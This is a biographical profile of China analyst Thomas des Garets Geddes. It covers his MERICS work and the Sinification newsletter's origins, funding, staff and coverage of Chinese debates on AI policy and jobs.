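# Thomas des Garets Geddes, Founder of the Sinification Newsletter: Education, Career and Published Work

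## Education and work before the newsletter

Thomas des Garets Geddes is a China analyst and the founder and editor of Sinification, a newsletter that translates and discusses what Chinese scholars and policy advisers write about China and the world. Much of that writing appears only in Chinese, so people who follow Chinese policy debates in English, including debates about artificial intelligence, often depend on someone like Geddes to select and translate it.

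Most of the people des Garets Geddes translates are establishment intellectuals: academics, think-tank researchers and former officials who publish within the Chinese party-state's limits and may advise it. They are neither government spokesmen nor dissidents. Their articles can give outsiders some idea of which disagreements the authorities tolerate, but they are poor evidence of what the leadership has decided. He writes in *Sinification* that his goal is to explain the world as these people view it. His reason is that foreigners need other ways to work out where China is heading, because its political system is opaque, the authorities restrict information and research, and Chinese officials are hard for foreigners to engage with.

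Before he started the newsletter, Geddes worked as an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. He is an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London.

### Degrees and a retail business

Geddes took a BA in Chinese Studies at SOAS, the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, and an MSc in Sociology at Oxford, where he focused on Chinese nationalism. His RUSI biography, *Thomas des Garets Geddes*, gives these details and describes him as fluent in Mandarin. His own one-line biography on Sinification lists the same degrees. Neither biography says when he received them.

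The fullest account of his early career is a September 2020 contributor's note in *Towards a "Principles First Approach" in Europe's China Policy*, a collection of policy papers edited for MERICS by Huotari, Weidenfeld and Wessling (2020). According to the note, Geddes spent three years studying Mandarin at Yunnan University in Kunming, in south-western China. He also started an online retail company, which he ran from offices in Paris and Guangzhou from 2006 to 2012. Neither MERICS nor RUSI names the company or its products.

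The business is the only part of his life before 2020 with public dates, so the order of the rest is guesswork. The eight years between the end of the business and his first dated work for MERICS left enough time for a bachelor's degree and three years in Kunming, but he could have learned some or all of his Chinese before he opened an office in Guangzhou.

Geddes probably took his Oxford MSc after September 2020. The note from that month mentions SOAS and Kunming but not the MSc. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because Huotari and colleagues list a master's degree or a doctorate for every other analyst who contributed. If he did take the degree later, his formal study of Chinese nationalism came after all the MERICS work described below.

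### The post at MERICS

MERICS has published no start or end date for his employment. His dated podcasts and articles there run from May to September 2020, so he was on the staff at least during those months.

His title at MERICS also varies. The institute introduced him as a junior analyst in May and September 2020, but as a "MERICS analyst" in June, presumably as shorthand. RUSI and Sinification both use "analyst". His MERICS staff page now lists him as a "Former Research Fellow", which may mean he took on a different role after September 2020 and perhaps stayed for some time, but the page gives no dates.

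Nearly everything he produced in 2020 was about China's role in the United Nations, its relations with France or Britain, or what MERICS called the Greater China region, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau.

### Two podcasts from the first months of the pandemic

In May 2020 Geddes and Hanns Maull, a senior policy fellow at MERICS, spoke as analysts on the institute's podcast about China and the World Health Organization. MERICS dates the episode, which runs about 26 minutes, 18 May in its podcast feed and 20 May on its website.

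The timing mattered because the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's 194 member states, opened on 18 May. Taiwan is not a member, but the pandemic had strengthened the case for restoring its access to the assembly, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taiwan and the WHO in 2020* explained that month. The pandemic had also won Taiwan more international support, despite Beijing's opposition. Donald Trump and others were accusing the WHO and its director general, Tedros Adhanom, of acting too slowly at the start of the outbreak and being too close to China.

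According to the summary in MERICS's *China and the WHO*, Maull and Geddes discussed the organisation's relationship with China, how that relationship had affected the response to Covid-19, and how Taiwan complicated matters. MERICS offers the recording but lists no transcript, and it does not attribute any particular answer to either man in its summary. The line in the episode's title, "Global Health is an issue of international cooperation", is also unattributed, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Geddes's.

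On 4 June 2020 he returned, this time to interview Tom Tugendhat, a British Conservative MP since 2015 and chairman of the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the government's foreign policy. A few weeks earlier, Tugendhat and other Conservative MPs had formed the China Research Group to promote what they called "fresh thinking" about how Britain should respond to China's rise. The Wire China's *Tom Tugendhat on Why China Moved Too Early* describes the group as a think tank within parliament.

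In the interview, which lasts about 25 minutes, Tugendhat explains why he and his colleagues set up the group, discusses how Britain and the European Union might work together on China, and criticises China's handling of the outbreak. Britain had left the EU that January, and on the day the interview came out MERICS also published a newsletter item on how the EU had diverged from Britain and the United States over Beijing's planned security law for Hong Kong.

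Here too MERICS has published audio but no transcript. The views in its summary, *British MP Tom Tugendhat on the new China Research Group*, and the remark in the title that "we need to understand China better" are Tugendhat's. The episode is evidence of what Geddes was working on and of the kind of guest MERICS trusted a junior analyst to interview, but only weak evidence of what he thought about China.

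### Articles for MERICS

His written work is more informative on that point, although he shared the byline on both of the pieces that can be dated.

On 25 August 2020 he and Katja Drinhausen, a MERICS analyst who worked on Chinese law and civil rights, published the comment "Hong Kong: First repress, then remold". Beijing had imposed a national security law on the city about eight weeks earlier. MERICS's *Hong Kong* page shows the comment with a photograph of the University of Hong Kong, and MERICS also files it under education. "Remold" therefore probably refers, at least in part, to what the authorities wanted from schools and universities.

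The longer piece, *Delivering Global Public Goods*, is a chapter by Grünberg and des Garets Geddes in the September 2020 collection. It is about how the EU should deal with China on climate change and global health. Global public goods, such as a stable climate or the early control of an epidemic, benefit many countries no matter who pays for them, so each government has a reason to leave the cost to others.

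Geddes and Nis Grünberg signed the whole chapter jointly, and MERICS does not say who wrote which part. Grünberg's specialities included the Chinese energy sector, and Geddes covered China in the UN system, which includes the WHO. These specialities do not establish that Grünberg wrote the climate half and Geddes the health half.

They argue that Beijing had become more active on climate and health partly because of problems at home, such as its dependence on fossil fuels, and partly because other governments had pressed it to behave as a "responsible stakeholder". It had also seen a chance to improve its image while the United States under Trump was withdrawing from international commitments. This last motive worries them most. They accept that China and Europe might increasingly share ambitions on these subjects, and even that their different political systems "should not matter that much"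 here. But they thought Beijing had put propaganda ahead of substance during the pandemic, and that the resulting lack of trust made practical cooperation very hard.

They contrasted China's climate promises with its expansion of coal power. In the first six months of 2020, China approved new coal-fired plants with 48 gigawatts of capacity. It was also closing old plants, but its total coal capacity still grew by a net 20 gigawatts in the first eight months of the year. Chinese leaders also promoted the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building and lending abroad, as green. But well over half of its investment and financing had gone to energy projects, many of them coal plants.

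Grünberg and des Garets Geddes conclude that the EU should support the Belt and Road Initiative and the China-backed Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank only in return for binding commitments on climate and sound finance. They would also attach climate conditions to trade, investment and scientific cooperation. They acknowledge that the EU had few tools for changing Chinese behaviour, had even less influence without American pressure on Beijing, and would need stricter climate policies of its own before it could demand them of others. They complain that China had made no concrete long-term commitment to match the EU's target of zero carbon by 2050. This complaint was soon out of date, as Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2020 that China would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060.

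The health half covers the same topics as the podcast with Maull and is the closest thing in print to Geddes's answers to those questions. China had kept a fairly low profile in the WHO after critics accused it of covering up the 2003 SARS outbreak. From 2017 it took a larger role, and its contributions more than tripled, to around 221 million dollars for the 2020–2021 budget. Grünberg and des Garets Geddes object more to how Beijing used its position than to the money. They write that it stifled criticism of its slow and opaque early response in Wuhan and kept refusing to let Taiwan observe the World Health Assembly. In their view, that refusal deepened the worry that China's political interests conflicted with the WHO's mission.

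They also describe the Health Silk Road, a little-known branch of the Belt and Road Initiative that China announced in 2015 to promote health cooperation, mainly with developing countries. During the pandemic, Beijing revived the label and used it for its mask deliveries and digital health applications. The WHO gave the scheme some support, and they take this as a sign that a larger role in international health bodies could advance China's wider ambitions.

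They advised EU member states to fill the space the United States was leaving in the WHO and to counter Beijing's attempts to rewrite the rules. They said Europe should use its money and diplomatic weight to reform how the organisation raises funds, manages emergencies and investigates epidemics afterwards. It should also help Taiwan obtain observer status, push back against Chinese disinformation about the virus and hold Beijing to the donations it announced, while continuing to work with China on specific health projects and research.

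Grünberg and Geddes wrote the paper as policy advice from a European standpoint. They criticised Beijing throughout, but more mildly than the rest of the collection did. Mikko Huotari and Jan Weidenfeld wrote in the collection's introduction that European leaders could no longer give China's leaders the benefit of the doubt. Grünberg and Geddes still saw people inside the Chinese system whom Europe could encourage, such as doctors, scientists and environmentalists.

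They also told the EU to get better at "doing its homework" on China's domestic policies. Only one of the ten endnotes in their own chapter cites a text in Chinese, an article in the army's newspaper used as an example of state propaganda.

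## How Sinification began, how it is funded and who works on it

Geddes launched Sinification in October 2022, soon after leaving MERICS. He wrote the first issue on or just after 20 October, since it mentions Liz Truss's decision "to resign on Thursday" as British prime minister. By 24 October, Discourse Power, another newsletter about China, had reprinted it with his permission.

Before launching Sinification on Substack, Thomas des Garets Geddes was already collecting and translating Chinese commentaries on current events for his Twitter feed. In *Introducing Sinification*, the note that Discourse Power ran above the reprint, Tuvia (2022) describes finding the feed and contacting him. The newsletter offered a free archive of the translations and a weekly round-up of what Chinese academics and think tanks were writing about world affairs.

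It is less clear why he turned the feed into a newsletter at that point. His statement about China's opacity explains what such a newsletter is for, but not how he came to start one. Leaving MERICS may be part of the reason, since he had worked for it for several years "until recently", in Tuvia's words, and would have needed somewhere else to publish regularly. He had not broken with the institute, though, as in the first issue he refers to an article he had just written for it about how Chinese analysts saw Germany.

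According to Tuvia, Geddes's retail company sold furniture, and running it first interested him in China. If Tuvia has the order right, Geddes took both degrees after running the business and before his time at MERICS, which is evidence against dating the Oxford degree after September 2020.

Geddes introduced Sinification's third edition, *Chip War*, as "a newsletter focusing on foreign affairs as viewed from China". It came out after Rishi Sunak had replaced Truss, so the newsletter was keeping roughly to its weekly schedule. Its scope has since widened, and by 2025 Sinification described its subject as the debates that shape "thought and policy in China", which includes the economy and society as well as diplomacy.

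### From reader support to a charity

In the last issue of 2022, Geddes wrote about the newsletter's future (Sinification, 2022). He had not expected "such a niche publication" to find a following so quickly, and he said readers' comments had kept him going. He did not yet know where to take it, and the biggest problem was money. He had hoped for support from an unnamed research institute, but the plan had fallen through.

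His fallback was an optional subscription from January 2023, modelled on Wikipedia and the Guardian, which ask readers to contribute but let everyone read for free. He did not expect it to raise much money, and he promised to spend any proceeds on the newsletter. He wrote that he most needed a part-time research assistant or volunteers to help with the translations.

Sinification did start charging, but payment is not entirely voluntary. Some back issues that Tuvia had advertised as free now require a subscription or a free trial, including most of the issue in which Geddes proposed optional payment. Two of the five latest issues that the newsletter directory Reletter listed in late 2026 were for paying subscribers.

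On 29 July 2024, the Charity Commission for England and Wales registered a charity with the same name as the newsletter. The Commission's *Governing document SINIFICATION* page lists it as a "foundation" charitable incorporated organisation (CIO). A CIO can employ people and sign contracts in its own name, and in a foundation CIO the trustees are normally the only members. The charity's stated purpose, which is broad enough to cover much more than a newsletter, is to advance public education by promoting "the study, understanding and discussion of China" through research and the provision of information.

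The Charity Commission's *Trustees SINIFICATION* page lists three trustees, who are legally responsible for controlling the charity. Philip Shetler-Jones and Colin Mills have served since the day it was registered, and Max Zenglein, who chairs the board, joined on 10 September 2025. Geddes is not a trustee. The register gives no biographies, but the names match those of a RUSI researcher on Asian security, an Oxford sociologist and a former chief economist of MERICS, respectively. Geddes therefore seems to have found his board in the places where he had studied and worked.

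His title has changed too. He is listed as "Founder and editor" on an older Sinification page, and RUSI still uses that description, but his Reletter profile now reads "Exec. Director". Sinification had an executive director post by autumn 2025, when it was advertising for an analyst who would report to the executive director. The newsletter has also moved from a .com address to a .org one, which non-profit organisations usually choose.

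The only known outside funder is the Ford Foundation, a private foundation in New York. It approved $152,648 for Sinification in October 2025 and added $200,000 in January 2026. The grant totals $352,648 for the three years from August 2025 to July 2028, or about $117,500 a year. The job board Jobleads listed the analyst's post at £30,000 to £40,000 a year, so the grant could pay for about two analysts and little else.

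Sinification's funding is much stronger than it was in December 2022, but it is not secure in the long term. In its advertisement for a *China Analyst / Editor*, the charity offered an initial 12-month contract and described any extension as "funding-dependent". It also wanted someone with experience of fundraising and dealing with philanthropic funders.

Sinification's subscription income is unknown, so it cannot be compared with the Ford money. The Charity Commission's *Financial history SINIFICATION* page shows no accounts, because a new charity has until ten months after the end of its first financial period to file them. A description on the directory Newsletterly includes the newsletter's pledge to be "non-partisan and independent". A foundation grant does not break that pledge, but until the charity publishes accounts, outsiders cannot judge how far it depends on one donor.

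### Schedule and readership

Sinification began as a weekly round-up, with extracts from several Chinese authors in each issue. By the summer of 2024, most issues featured a single author, and Geddes sometimes split a long text over two days. He and his colleagues published 12 issues in about nine weeks, only a little more than one a week.

Reletter now describes the newsletter as twice weekly, which is consistent with the five issues it lists for one fortnight in late 2026. The average over the newsletter's four years is lower, at little more than one issue a week, based on the directory's count of 240 issues.

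Since January 2026 Sinification has also produced a monthly edition for subscribers to Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter about China. Bishop announced the arrangement at the top of Sinification's *China’s Policy and Intellectual Debates* (2026) and pointed his readers to Sinification's own weekly subscriptions. He gave no financial terms, so the arrangement may bring in income or may only help Sinification reach more people.

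The only public readership figure is "Over 10,000 China watchers" in 150 countries, among them diplomats, policymakers, academics, executives and journalists. It comes from the same Newsletterly entry as the pledge of independence. The entry is undated and does not separate paying subscribers from free ones. Its wording reads like Sinification's description of itself, which the directory probably copied, so the figure is best treated as the newsletter's own rough estimate from some point before late 2026. It would not include Sinocism subscribers who read only the monthly edition.

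### From one author to a team

Geddes eventually got the help he had asked for in 2022. Sinification's archive page for 5 July to early September 2024 shows the early stage of this change. Nine of the 12 issues carry his name alone. He shares the byline with Daniel Crain on one, about the scholar Zhang Shuhua's case for Chinese democracy. The other two, by Jacob Mardell, form a two-part piece on Yan Yilong's view of American hegemony. The charity was only a few weeks old at that point, and the foot of the page still listed Geddes personally as the copyright holder.

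Mardell is now the lead analyst. Like Geddes, he came from MERICS, where he was the institute's expert on the Belt and Road Initiative. According to a profile from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, he has done field research in more than twenty countries, from Eastern Europe to Latin America. The Jamestown Foundation's *Jacob Mardell* also describes him as editorial coordinator of the "Spheres of Influence" project at n-ost, a German media organisation. In July 2026 he, not Geddes, signed the introduction to the monthly edition for Sinocism.

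James Farquharson, a research analyst, studied Chinese at Cambridge and took a master's degree in late-Qing history at Peking University, according to his profile on Reletter. In 2025 he translated and introduced a speech on AI and manufacturing by Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. In his introduction to Sinification's *China's AI Moment*, he finds some of Di's bluntness refreshing but doubts that exporting short videos in Chinese formats would spread Chinese values.

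Those are Farquharson's judgements. Anyone who quotes the newsletter now has to check who signed the passage, whereas in 2022 a reader could reasonably assume that any comment outside the quotation marks was Geddes's.

Guests also write for Sinification. One 2025 issue, a debate between two Chinese scholars about Donald Trump's campaign against Harvard, opens with an introduction by Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica Podcast and was a founding member of the Chinese rock band Tang Dynasty. Paddy Stephens translated the debate, and Geddes added a short note introducing Kuo. In *Killing Freedom in the Name of Freedom*, Kuo places the exchange in the context of Chinese liberals' long habit of idealising the United States. He also questions the translation of the Chinese insult *baizuo* as "white leftists", which he thinks may be too gentle, and suggests "libtards" as closer to the tone.

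Reletter lists four more authors for the newsletter. Timothy Cheek is a historian at the University of British Columbia who works on the Chinese Communist Party and Chinese intellectuals, and Orna Naftali holds a chair in Chinese studies at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The other two are Xie Yanmei and Finbarr Bermingham. The listing suggests that each has had a byline, but the directory does not link them to particular issues, so the byline could be for an essay, an introduction like Kuo's or a share in a translation.

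Sinification now uses AI for some of the drafting too. Its small team produces a monthly edition for Sinocism, and the January 2026 edition had more than thirty summaries of Chinese articles and interviews. In July, Sinification's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026) opened with a note that AI had helped draft that month's summaries. According to the note, the editors chose the material, decided which points to bring out and in what order, and revised every summary before publication.

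A notice in Sinification's 2025 issues offered translators project-based work with flexible hours. Applicants needed to have passed HSK 6, for years the highest level of China's official test of Chinese for foreigners, or an equivalent. They also needed a solid background in China-related study or work, strong writing and translation skills, and native English, specified in the notice as "≠ near-native". The emphasis on English makes sense because a translator has to catch distinctions, such as that between a warning and a threat, and reproduce them for diplomats who will not see the original.

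The language requirements for the analyst's post that autumn were looser. Sinification asked for "exceptional" English, without mentioning native speakers, and enough Mandarin to translate and summarise difficult policy and academic texts. But candidates also needed a master's degree, at least two years of professional research on China and some experience of living there. The analyst would edit outside translators' work, brief journalists and policymakers, and write analyses within 24 to 72 hours of important news. The charity also asked for experience of organising events, knowledge of China's dealings with developing countries, and the ability to design surveys and analyse the results with statistical software.

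Surveys and policy briefings are think-tank work, so the advertisement suggests that Sinification wanted to become more like a think tank. The advertisement circulated in at least two versions. The version headed Sinification's *China Analyst / Researcher / Editor* also invited applications for paid internships, while the other mentioned only short internships. Jobleads classed the post as "entry level".

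## What an issue contains, with its coverage of AI as the example

A full-length issue of Sinification usually has an introduction, a list of "Key Points", a short profile of the Chinese author and then the author's text. The 2025 issue *Sinicising AI* follows this pattern. In it, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian argues that China cannot build a distinctly Chinese AI until it has a social science of its own.

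James Farquharson, not Geddes, wrote the introduction. He begins in 1975, when Deng Xiaoping was briefly back in government and trying to revive Chinese science after years of Maoist attacks on intellectuals. Deng thought he needed theory to justify the change, so he supported new philosophy and social science departments inside the Academy of Sciences. Farquharson cites Ezra Vogel's biography of Deng for this, with page numbers. He then mentions two Chinese critics of the search for home-grown theory, the international relations scholar Yan Xuetong, who attributes the idea of a "China school" to political vanity, and the economist Zhang Weiying, who blames a "resentment complex". Zheng mentions neither critic in the interview, so their objections appear only in the introduction.

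The twelve Key Points condense and reorder the interview. Zheng discusses AI at any length in only three of his fourteen answers, but the first four points are all about technology. Some of the wording is also stronger than his. According to one point, AI is speeding up "an unwanted convergence of civilisations", whereas Zheng talks about convergence in how people produce knowledge and, separately, about Chinese and American AI becoming more alike. The list leaves out his bleakest remark about AI, that people freed from intellectual work may become unable to think, a condition he calls "artificial ignorance".

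According to the profile, Zheng was born in 1962 and is founding director of the Institute for International Affairs at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He works on international relations, nationalism, and Chinese politics and society. He studied at Peking University and then took a doctorate at Princeton, which is relevant to his complaint that Chinese scholars depend on Western theory.

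The text is an interview by Orange Wang and Wendy Wu, published in the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, on 15 September 2025. Sinification thanks the paper's editor for permission to share it and credits no translator, so the newsletter's own work in this issue was mostly choosing the text and preparing the material around it.

### Zheng's case for a Chinese social science

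Zheng claims that the humanities and social sciences determine what technology means to a society. Chinese scholars took their social science from the West, where researchers developed it to explain Western societies, and he thinks it has failed to explain Confucian, Islamic or Indian ones. He argues that AI increases this dependence on the West because a language model distils whatever its developers feed it, and the best papers, including those by Chinese scientists, are mostly in English. So DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese model at the time, produces knowledge in the same way as ChatGPT, and anyone who uses either to build a Chinese "knowledge system" will find it very hard to avoid "a process of colonisation".

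Zheng wants to change what goes into the models. China has long historical records and four decades of economic reform to draw on, but scholars would first have to turn that experience into concepts. He says they should keep Western methods but set Western theories aside, as the sociologist Fei Xiaotong did when he used Western methods to interpret Chinese life in *Peasant Life in China*. Zheng also proposes the concept of an "active society". He thinks "civil society" implies opposition to the state, whereas China has no clear line between state and society. He is scathing about universities that claim to have already built an independent knowledge system, and says some economics books have merely replaced "Western" with "Chinese" in the title.

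The weak point in Zheng's argument is the step from English-language data to Western ideas. He gives no example of a DeepSeek answer that a model trained on better Chinese material would have got right. He also does not discuss the later stages of training, in which developers adjust how a model answers and Chinese companies already keep it within official limits. Pointing to those stages would not fully answer him, though, because his complaint is about missing concepts, not forbidden opinions.

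He also wants China to regulate AI less. He says the United States has no federal framework, the European Union has stifled innovation with too many rules, and China is in between. As evidence that China regulates too much, he cites Manus, an AI start-up that had recently moved to Singapore.

### Two pieces by Di Dongsheng

*China's AI Moment*, the 2025 issue with Di Dongsheng's speech, has the same four parts. Farquharson's translation of the speech appears to be complete, since it runs through to "Thank you all!" with no notice of cuts. He adds explanatory notes and gives the original Chinese in square brackets after many difficult phrases. Sinification does not say whether Farquharson or Di supplied the six section headings.

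Sinification sometimes tells readers when it is printing only part of a text. *Western Ideological Exhaustion and China's Trump Opportunity* presents excerpts from two articles in which Zheng attacks Western liberalism. Farquharson translated and "put together" the excerpts, and a notice tells readers where to find the full versions. Besides explanations, the issue's notes include two corrections, which point out that Kurt Campbell, a former Biden administration official, did not propose what Zheng says he proposed.

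Di's speech is about whether AI can keep factories in China. The world's manufacturing centre has moved repeatedly over six centuries, and industry is usually expected to leave a country once its costs rise. Di thinks automation could end this pattern. He points to "dark factories" in places such as Shenzhen and Dongguan, which run around the clock while a few technicians watch from control rooms. These factories are evidence that some production no longer needs cheap labour, but not that whole industries will stay. Di accepts that some manufacturing has been leaving for Vietnam and India since 2012.

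Di and Zheng also disagree about what a Chinese model would do for China. Di believes that whoever leads in large models will shape the world's values, so he sees control of AI as a matter of survival for the Party and the nation. Zheng's complaint about DeepSeek implies that a country can own a successful model and still get Western ideas from it. Farquharson introduced both men but did not compare them on this point.

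Sinification later published *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by Di on the same rivalry, translated by Paddy Stephens. Di likens American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality and Chinese ones to craftsmen who get a little better at each job. He expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. He also wants Beijing to spread cheap, open-source AI abroad, "even at a loss if necessary", because he thinks the contest may depend on data and revenue from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States.

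Rebecca Arcesati, a lead analyst in the science and technology programme at MERICS, wrote the introduction. She points out that China may have an AI bubble of its own and that Di seems less concerned about it. The translation includes Di's claim that Chinese people have an ethnic gift for AI algorithms, as he says Black people have for sprinting and basketball. Neither the introduction nor the Key Points mention this claim, so someone who read only those would think the essay more respectable than it is.

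### The digest

Many other Chinese articles on AI get a single paragraph in a digest. Farquharson (2025) introduced the August edition as a round-up of pieces that "narrowly missed inclusion in the main newsletter". Sinification's *September 2025 Digest* (2025) includes a request for feedback from readers on "this new monthly digest". Sinification's *October Digest* had enough material to be split into parts. The first part has twenty entries, three of them on AI and chips.

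An entry gives the author's name and job, the outlet, usually the date, and the argument in roughly a hundred words or fewer. The editors mostly write the argument as a plain statement, without "he argues" or "she claims". This saves space, but it makes their paraphrase easy to mistake for the author's own words.

The August entry on Liu Jia, who works on the brain and intelligence at Tsinghua University, covers his view that AI models take on values through their algorithms and training. He thinks countries therefore need models of their own before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Otherwise, one world-view could dominate. Farquharson writes in his introduction that Liu warns of "sovereign-consciousness" in advanced AI models, which sounds like a warning about machines becoming self-aware, but the Chinese term in brackets,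 *zhuquan yishi*, ordinarily means an awareness of sovereignty.

Xue Zhaofeng, an economist at Peking University, argues in the October digest that regulators must accept that parts of AI development are not "governable". He means social changes that he considers largely irreversible, not AI systems escaping human control. His examples include people giving up their privacy, wanting to work less and being sorted ever more finely by data. He says regulators should weigh the benefits of each intervention against its drawbacks and be ready to retreat. The entry gives none of his evidence that these changes are irreversible, so readers cannot judge his position.

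In the same digest, Liu Dian and Xu Haosen compare state support for AI in China and America. They describe China's approach as state planning, with common standards and AI applications across the economy. They say America's approach relies on deregulation, support for huge projects and denying rivals access to chips and models. One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to block Chinese users from its chatbot, Claude. Sinification translates their label for the American approach as "market competition backed by government", but the Chinese in brackets is closer to "led by the whole of government", which makes the two countries look less different than they do in the English version.

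In the third entry, Tang Zhimin, a chip specialist in Shenzhen, argues that Chinese companies should build all their processors on RISC-V, an open instruction set architecture, because incompatible instruction sets make them duplicate one another's work. The entry wrongly calls such an architecture "software", when it is a specification of the instructions a processor can carry out, but this mistake doesn't affect Tang's argument.

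### AI in the 2026 digests

Jobs became a regular subject in 2026. Sinocism's February digest, *Chinese Debates on a Fragmenting Global Order* (2026), included the economist Cai Fang's warning that AI was pushing workers from high- to low-productivity sectors. Zhang Dandan and Li Jia wanted an early-warning system so that workers could get retraining and support in time.

By April, Cai was arguing for a universal basic income, which he thought simpler than giving everyone shares in AI assets. Sinocism's *Triangles and Chokepoints* (2026) presents this alongside a rival plan from Cao Heping of Peking University, who would pay displaced workers for the data they generate in daily life and when using AI models. Cao would limit support for AI companies to about 2.7 times what they put in and regulate their returns at around 15 per cent. The entry does not explain where either number comes from.

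In Sinocism's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), the May digest, Huang Yiping, also at Peking University, linked the problem to falling prices. Companies replace workers with AI, wages fall and people buy less. This puts companies under more pressure to cut costs, so they replace still more workers.

The digests also show how the argument over Manus changed. In 2025, Zheng saw the company's move to Singapore as a sign of too much regulation. In April 2026, after Beijing had ordered the cancellation of a deal between Manus and Meta, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University argued, by contrast, that commercial interests must give way to national-security review in sensitive parts of the AI industry.

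Several authors were less confident than Di about China's prospects. In May, Huang Ping, a colleague of Zheng's in Shenzhen, warned that Chinese AI could end up like the Chinese internet, strong at home but cut off from the world, unless Beijing used its new AI dialogue with Washington to help write the rules. Dai Mingjie complained in the same digest that Chinese companies were turning AI into "entertainment infrastructure" while American ones built it into weapons systems.

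Two entries in Sinocism's *changes unseen strategies uncharted*, the August digest, point to limits in Di's plan to win foreign markets with cheap, open models. Huang Yutao examines "token exports", in which Chinese companies sell AI output abroad by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. He notes that these services generally run in data centres outside China, so they use little Chinese electricity or computing power. Hou Hong doubts that open-source models can earn enough. The makers of Kimi, a Chinese model, had already changed their terms so that foreign cloud platforms needed a separate agreement to offer it.

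### What readers can check

A reader who knows Chinese can usually find the original article from its author, outlet and date. The bracketed phrases also help, as with Liu Jia, but the three AI entries in the August 2026 digest have none. Translators sometimes flag problems, as Stephens did after failing to find a public source for a remark that Di attributed to an American strategist.

Readers have no comparable way to check the selection. In the July 2026 digest, Jacob Mardell wrote that much of the month's commentary on AI was "boilerplate", so he and his colleagues had chosen two pieces that "resist triumphalism" about China's progress. In one, Zhu Songchun argues that China's deeper weakness is its dependence on American concepts, which is close to Zheng's complaint. Sinification was open about this choice, which makes the digest more interesting but probably also makes Chinese commentary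 on AI look more self-critical than it is. Its digests often end with a note that the authors range from "conservative hawks and state propagandists" to liberals, but the entries do not identify where each author falls in that range.

Other translation projects make different trade-offs. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI covers only AI and goes into more technical detail. Its *Around the Horn* covers a safety benchmark for AI agents and a model that the delivery company Meituan trained on Chinese chips. It describes the outlet behind each item, while Sinification describes the author. On Reading the China Dream, the historian David Ownby translates long essays by Chinese intellectuals, which suits readers who want a whole argument more than a quick view of the month's debate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes it easiest to check a translation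 against the original. Its version of *怎样看待AI就业冲击?*, an article on AI and employment, gives the Chinese and English paragraph by paragraph.

Geddes gives no signed view on AI risk or governance in any of these Sinification issues. His one signed contribution is a short note in the issue on Di's essay, introducing Arcesati as a former colleague and saying he is delighted to include her insights.

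## Essays and talks for other outlets

Geddes has three known pieces in outlets other than MERICS and his own newsletter. Tuvia's Discourse Power reprinted the first issue of Sinification. In May 2023 RUSI published his commentary on China's relations with Russia, and that December Sinocism ran his guest post on what Chinese scholars thought of Henry Kissinger. No podcast, panel or press quotation has turned up for 2025 or 2026, but he may have given some, since briefings for journalists and policymakers usually leave no public record.

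The reprinted issue is mostly quotation, with little of Geddes's own opinion. It includes the reactions of ten experts at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) to a new American security strategy, and an extract in which two academics advise Beijing to make use of American chip companies that lobby Washington in their own interest. The two essays are better evidence of how Geddes reads his sources and how far he trusts them, because in them he builds an argument from what Chinese scholars have written.

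### Reading the tea leaves on China and Russia

RUSI's *The Art of Tasseography* (2023) takes its title from the practice of telling fortunes from tea leaves. Geddes apparently refers to it in Sinification's *On Russia's Importance to China and the War in Ukraine*, where he mentions "an article I wrote for RUSI in May" that discussed the Russia specialist Zhao Huasheng at length. He doesn't give the title, but the RUSI commentary closely matches his description. It describes China-Russia relations "15 months into the war" in Ukraine, or May 2023, and relies on Zhao more than on anyone else.

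Geddes starts from the same premise as the newsletter, that officials will hardly ever talk frankly, so academic debate is one of the few sources of hints about what the leaders may be thinking and what advice they may be getting. It is a much better guide to the advice, because an article can show what arguments are circulating even if nobody in the leadership has read it. Geddes writes that analysts of the relationship, himself included, are "mostly just reading the tea leaves", and he makes fun of the alternative, in which body-language experts study a handshake between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

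Scholars are still worth reading partly because official language reveals so little. MERICS's *Decoding Chinese concepts for the global order* describes phrases such as "win-win cooperation" as too vague for foreigners to work out what they imply. At a panel that the Center for Strategic Translation held in Washington in January 2023, Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research compared the party's language to scripture and establishment intellectuals to the priests who interpret it. The moderator, Tanner Greer, raised the objection that an American think-tanker can write about China without President Biden acting on it. Rolland replied that she reads 50 or 100 papers and looks for recurring themes and terms, rather than asking whether Xi agrees with a given author.

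That answer is good for readers who want to know what Chinese experts are debating, but less useful for predicting what Beijing will do, which Geddes also tries to do in the commentary. David Ownby, who was on the same panel, said most of the Chinese authors he reads did not strike him as particularly connected with policy.

Sabine Mokry, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, argues in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (2025) that experts' influence depends on how close they are to the party-state and how clearly the leadership signals that it wants advice. From 2015 Beijing gave think tanks more support and a larger role in policy. After 2016 it tightened ideological control over universities, which left professors with less room to argue. She nevertheless finds that both groups had some influence. Analysts at SIIS and at an institute in Guangdong, neither close to the central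 government, helped shape the government's interest in reforming global economic governance.

This is hard to prove. One of Mokry's examples is Wang Yiwei, a scholar with close ties to the state, who argued in 2016 that China should offer widely applicable solutions to the world's problems. Beijing launched the Global Development Initiative in 2021. Wang's argument may have helped bring this about, or he may have had good official contacts and seen where policy was going. Huiyun Feng and Kai He (2019), in *Why do Chinese IR scholars matter?*, discuss four models of the relationship. The names of two, "epistemic community" and "free market", suggest that ideas can travel from scholars to the government, while "policy signalling" and "mirroring policy" suggest that scholars convey or repeat what officials already think. A reader abroad may not be able to tell from a published article which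 model applies.

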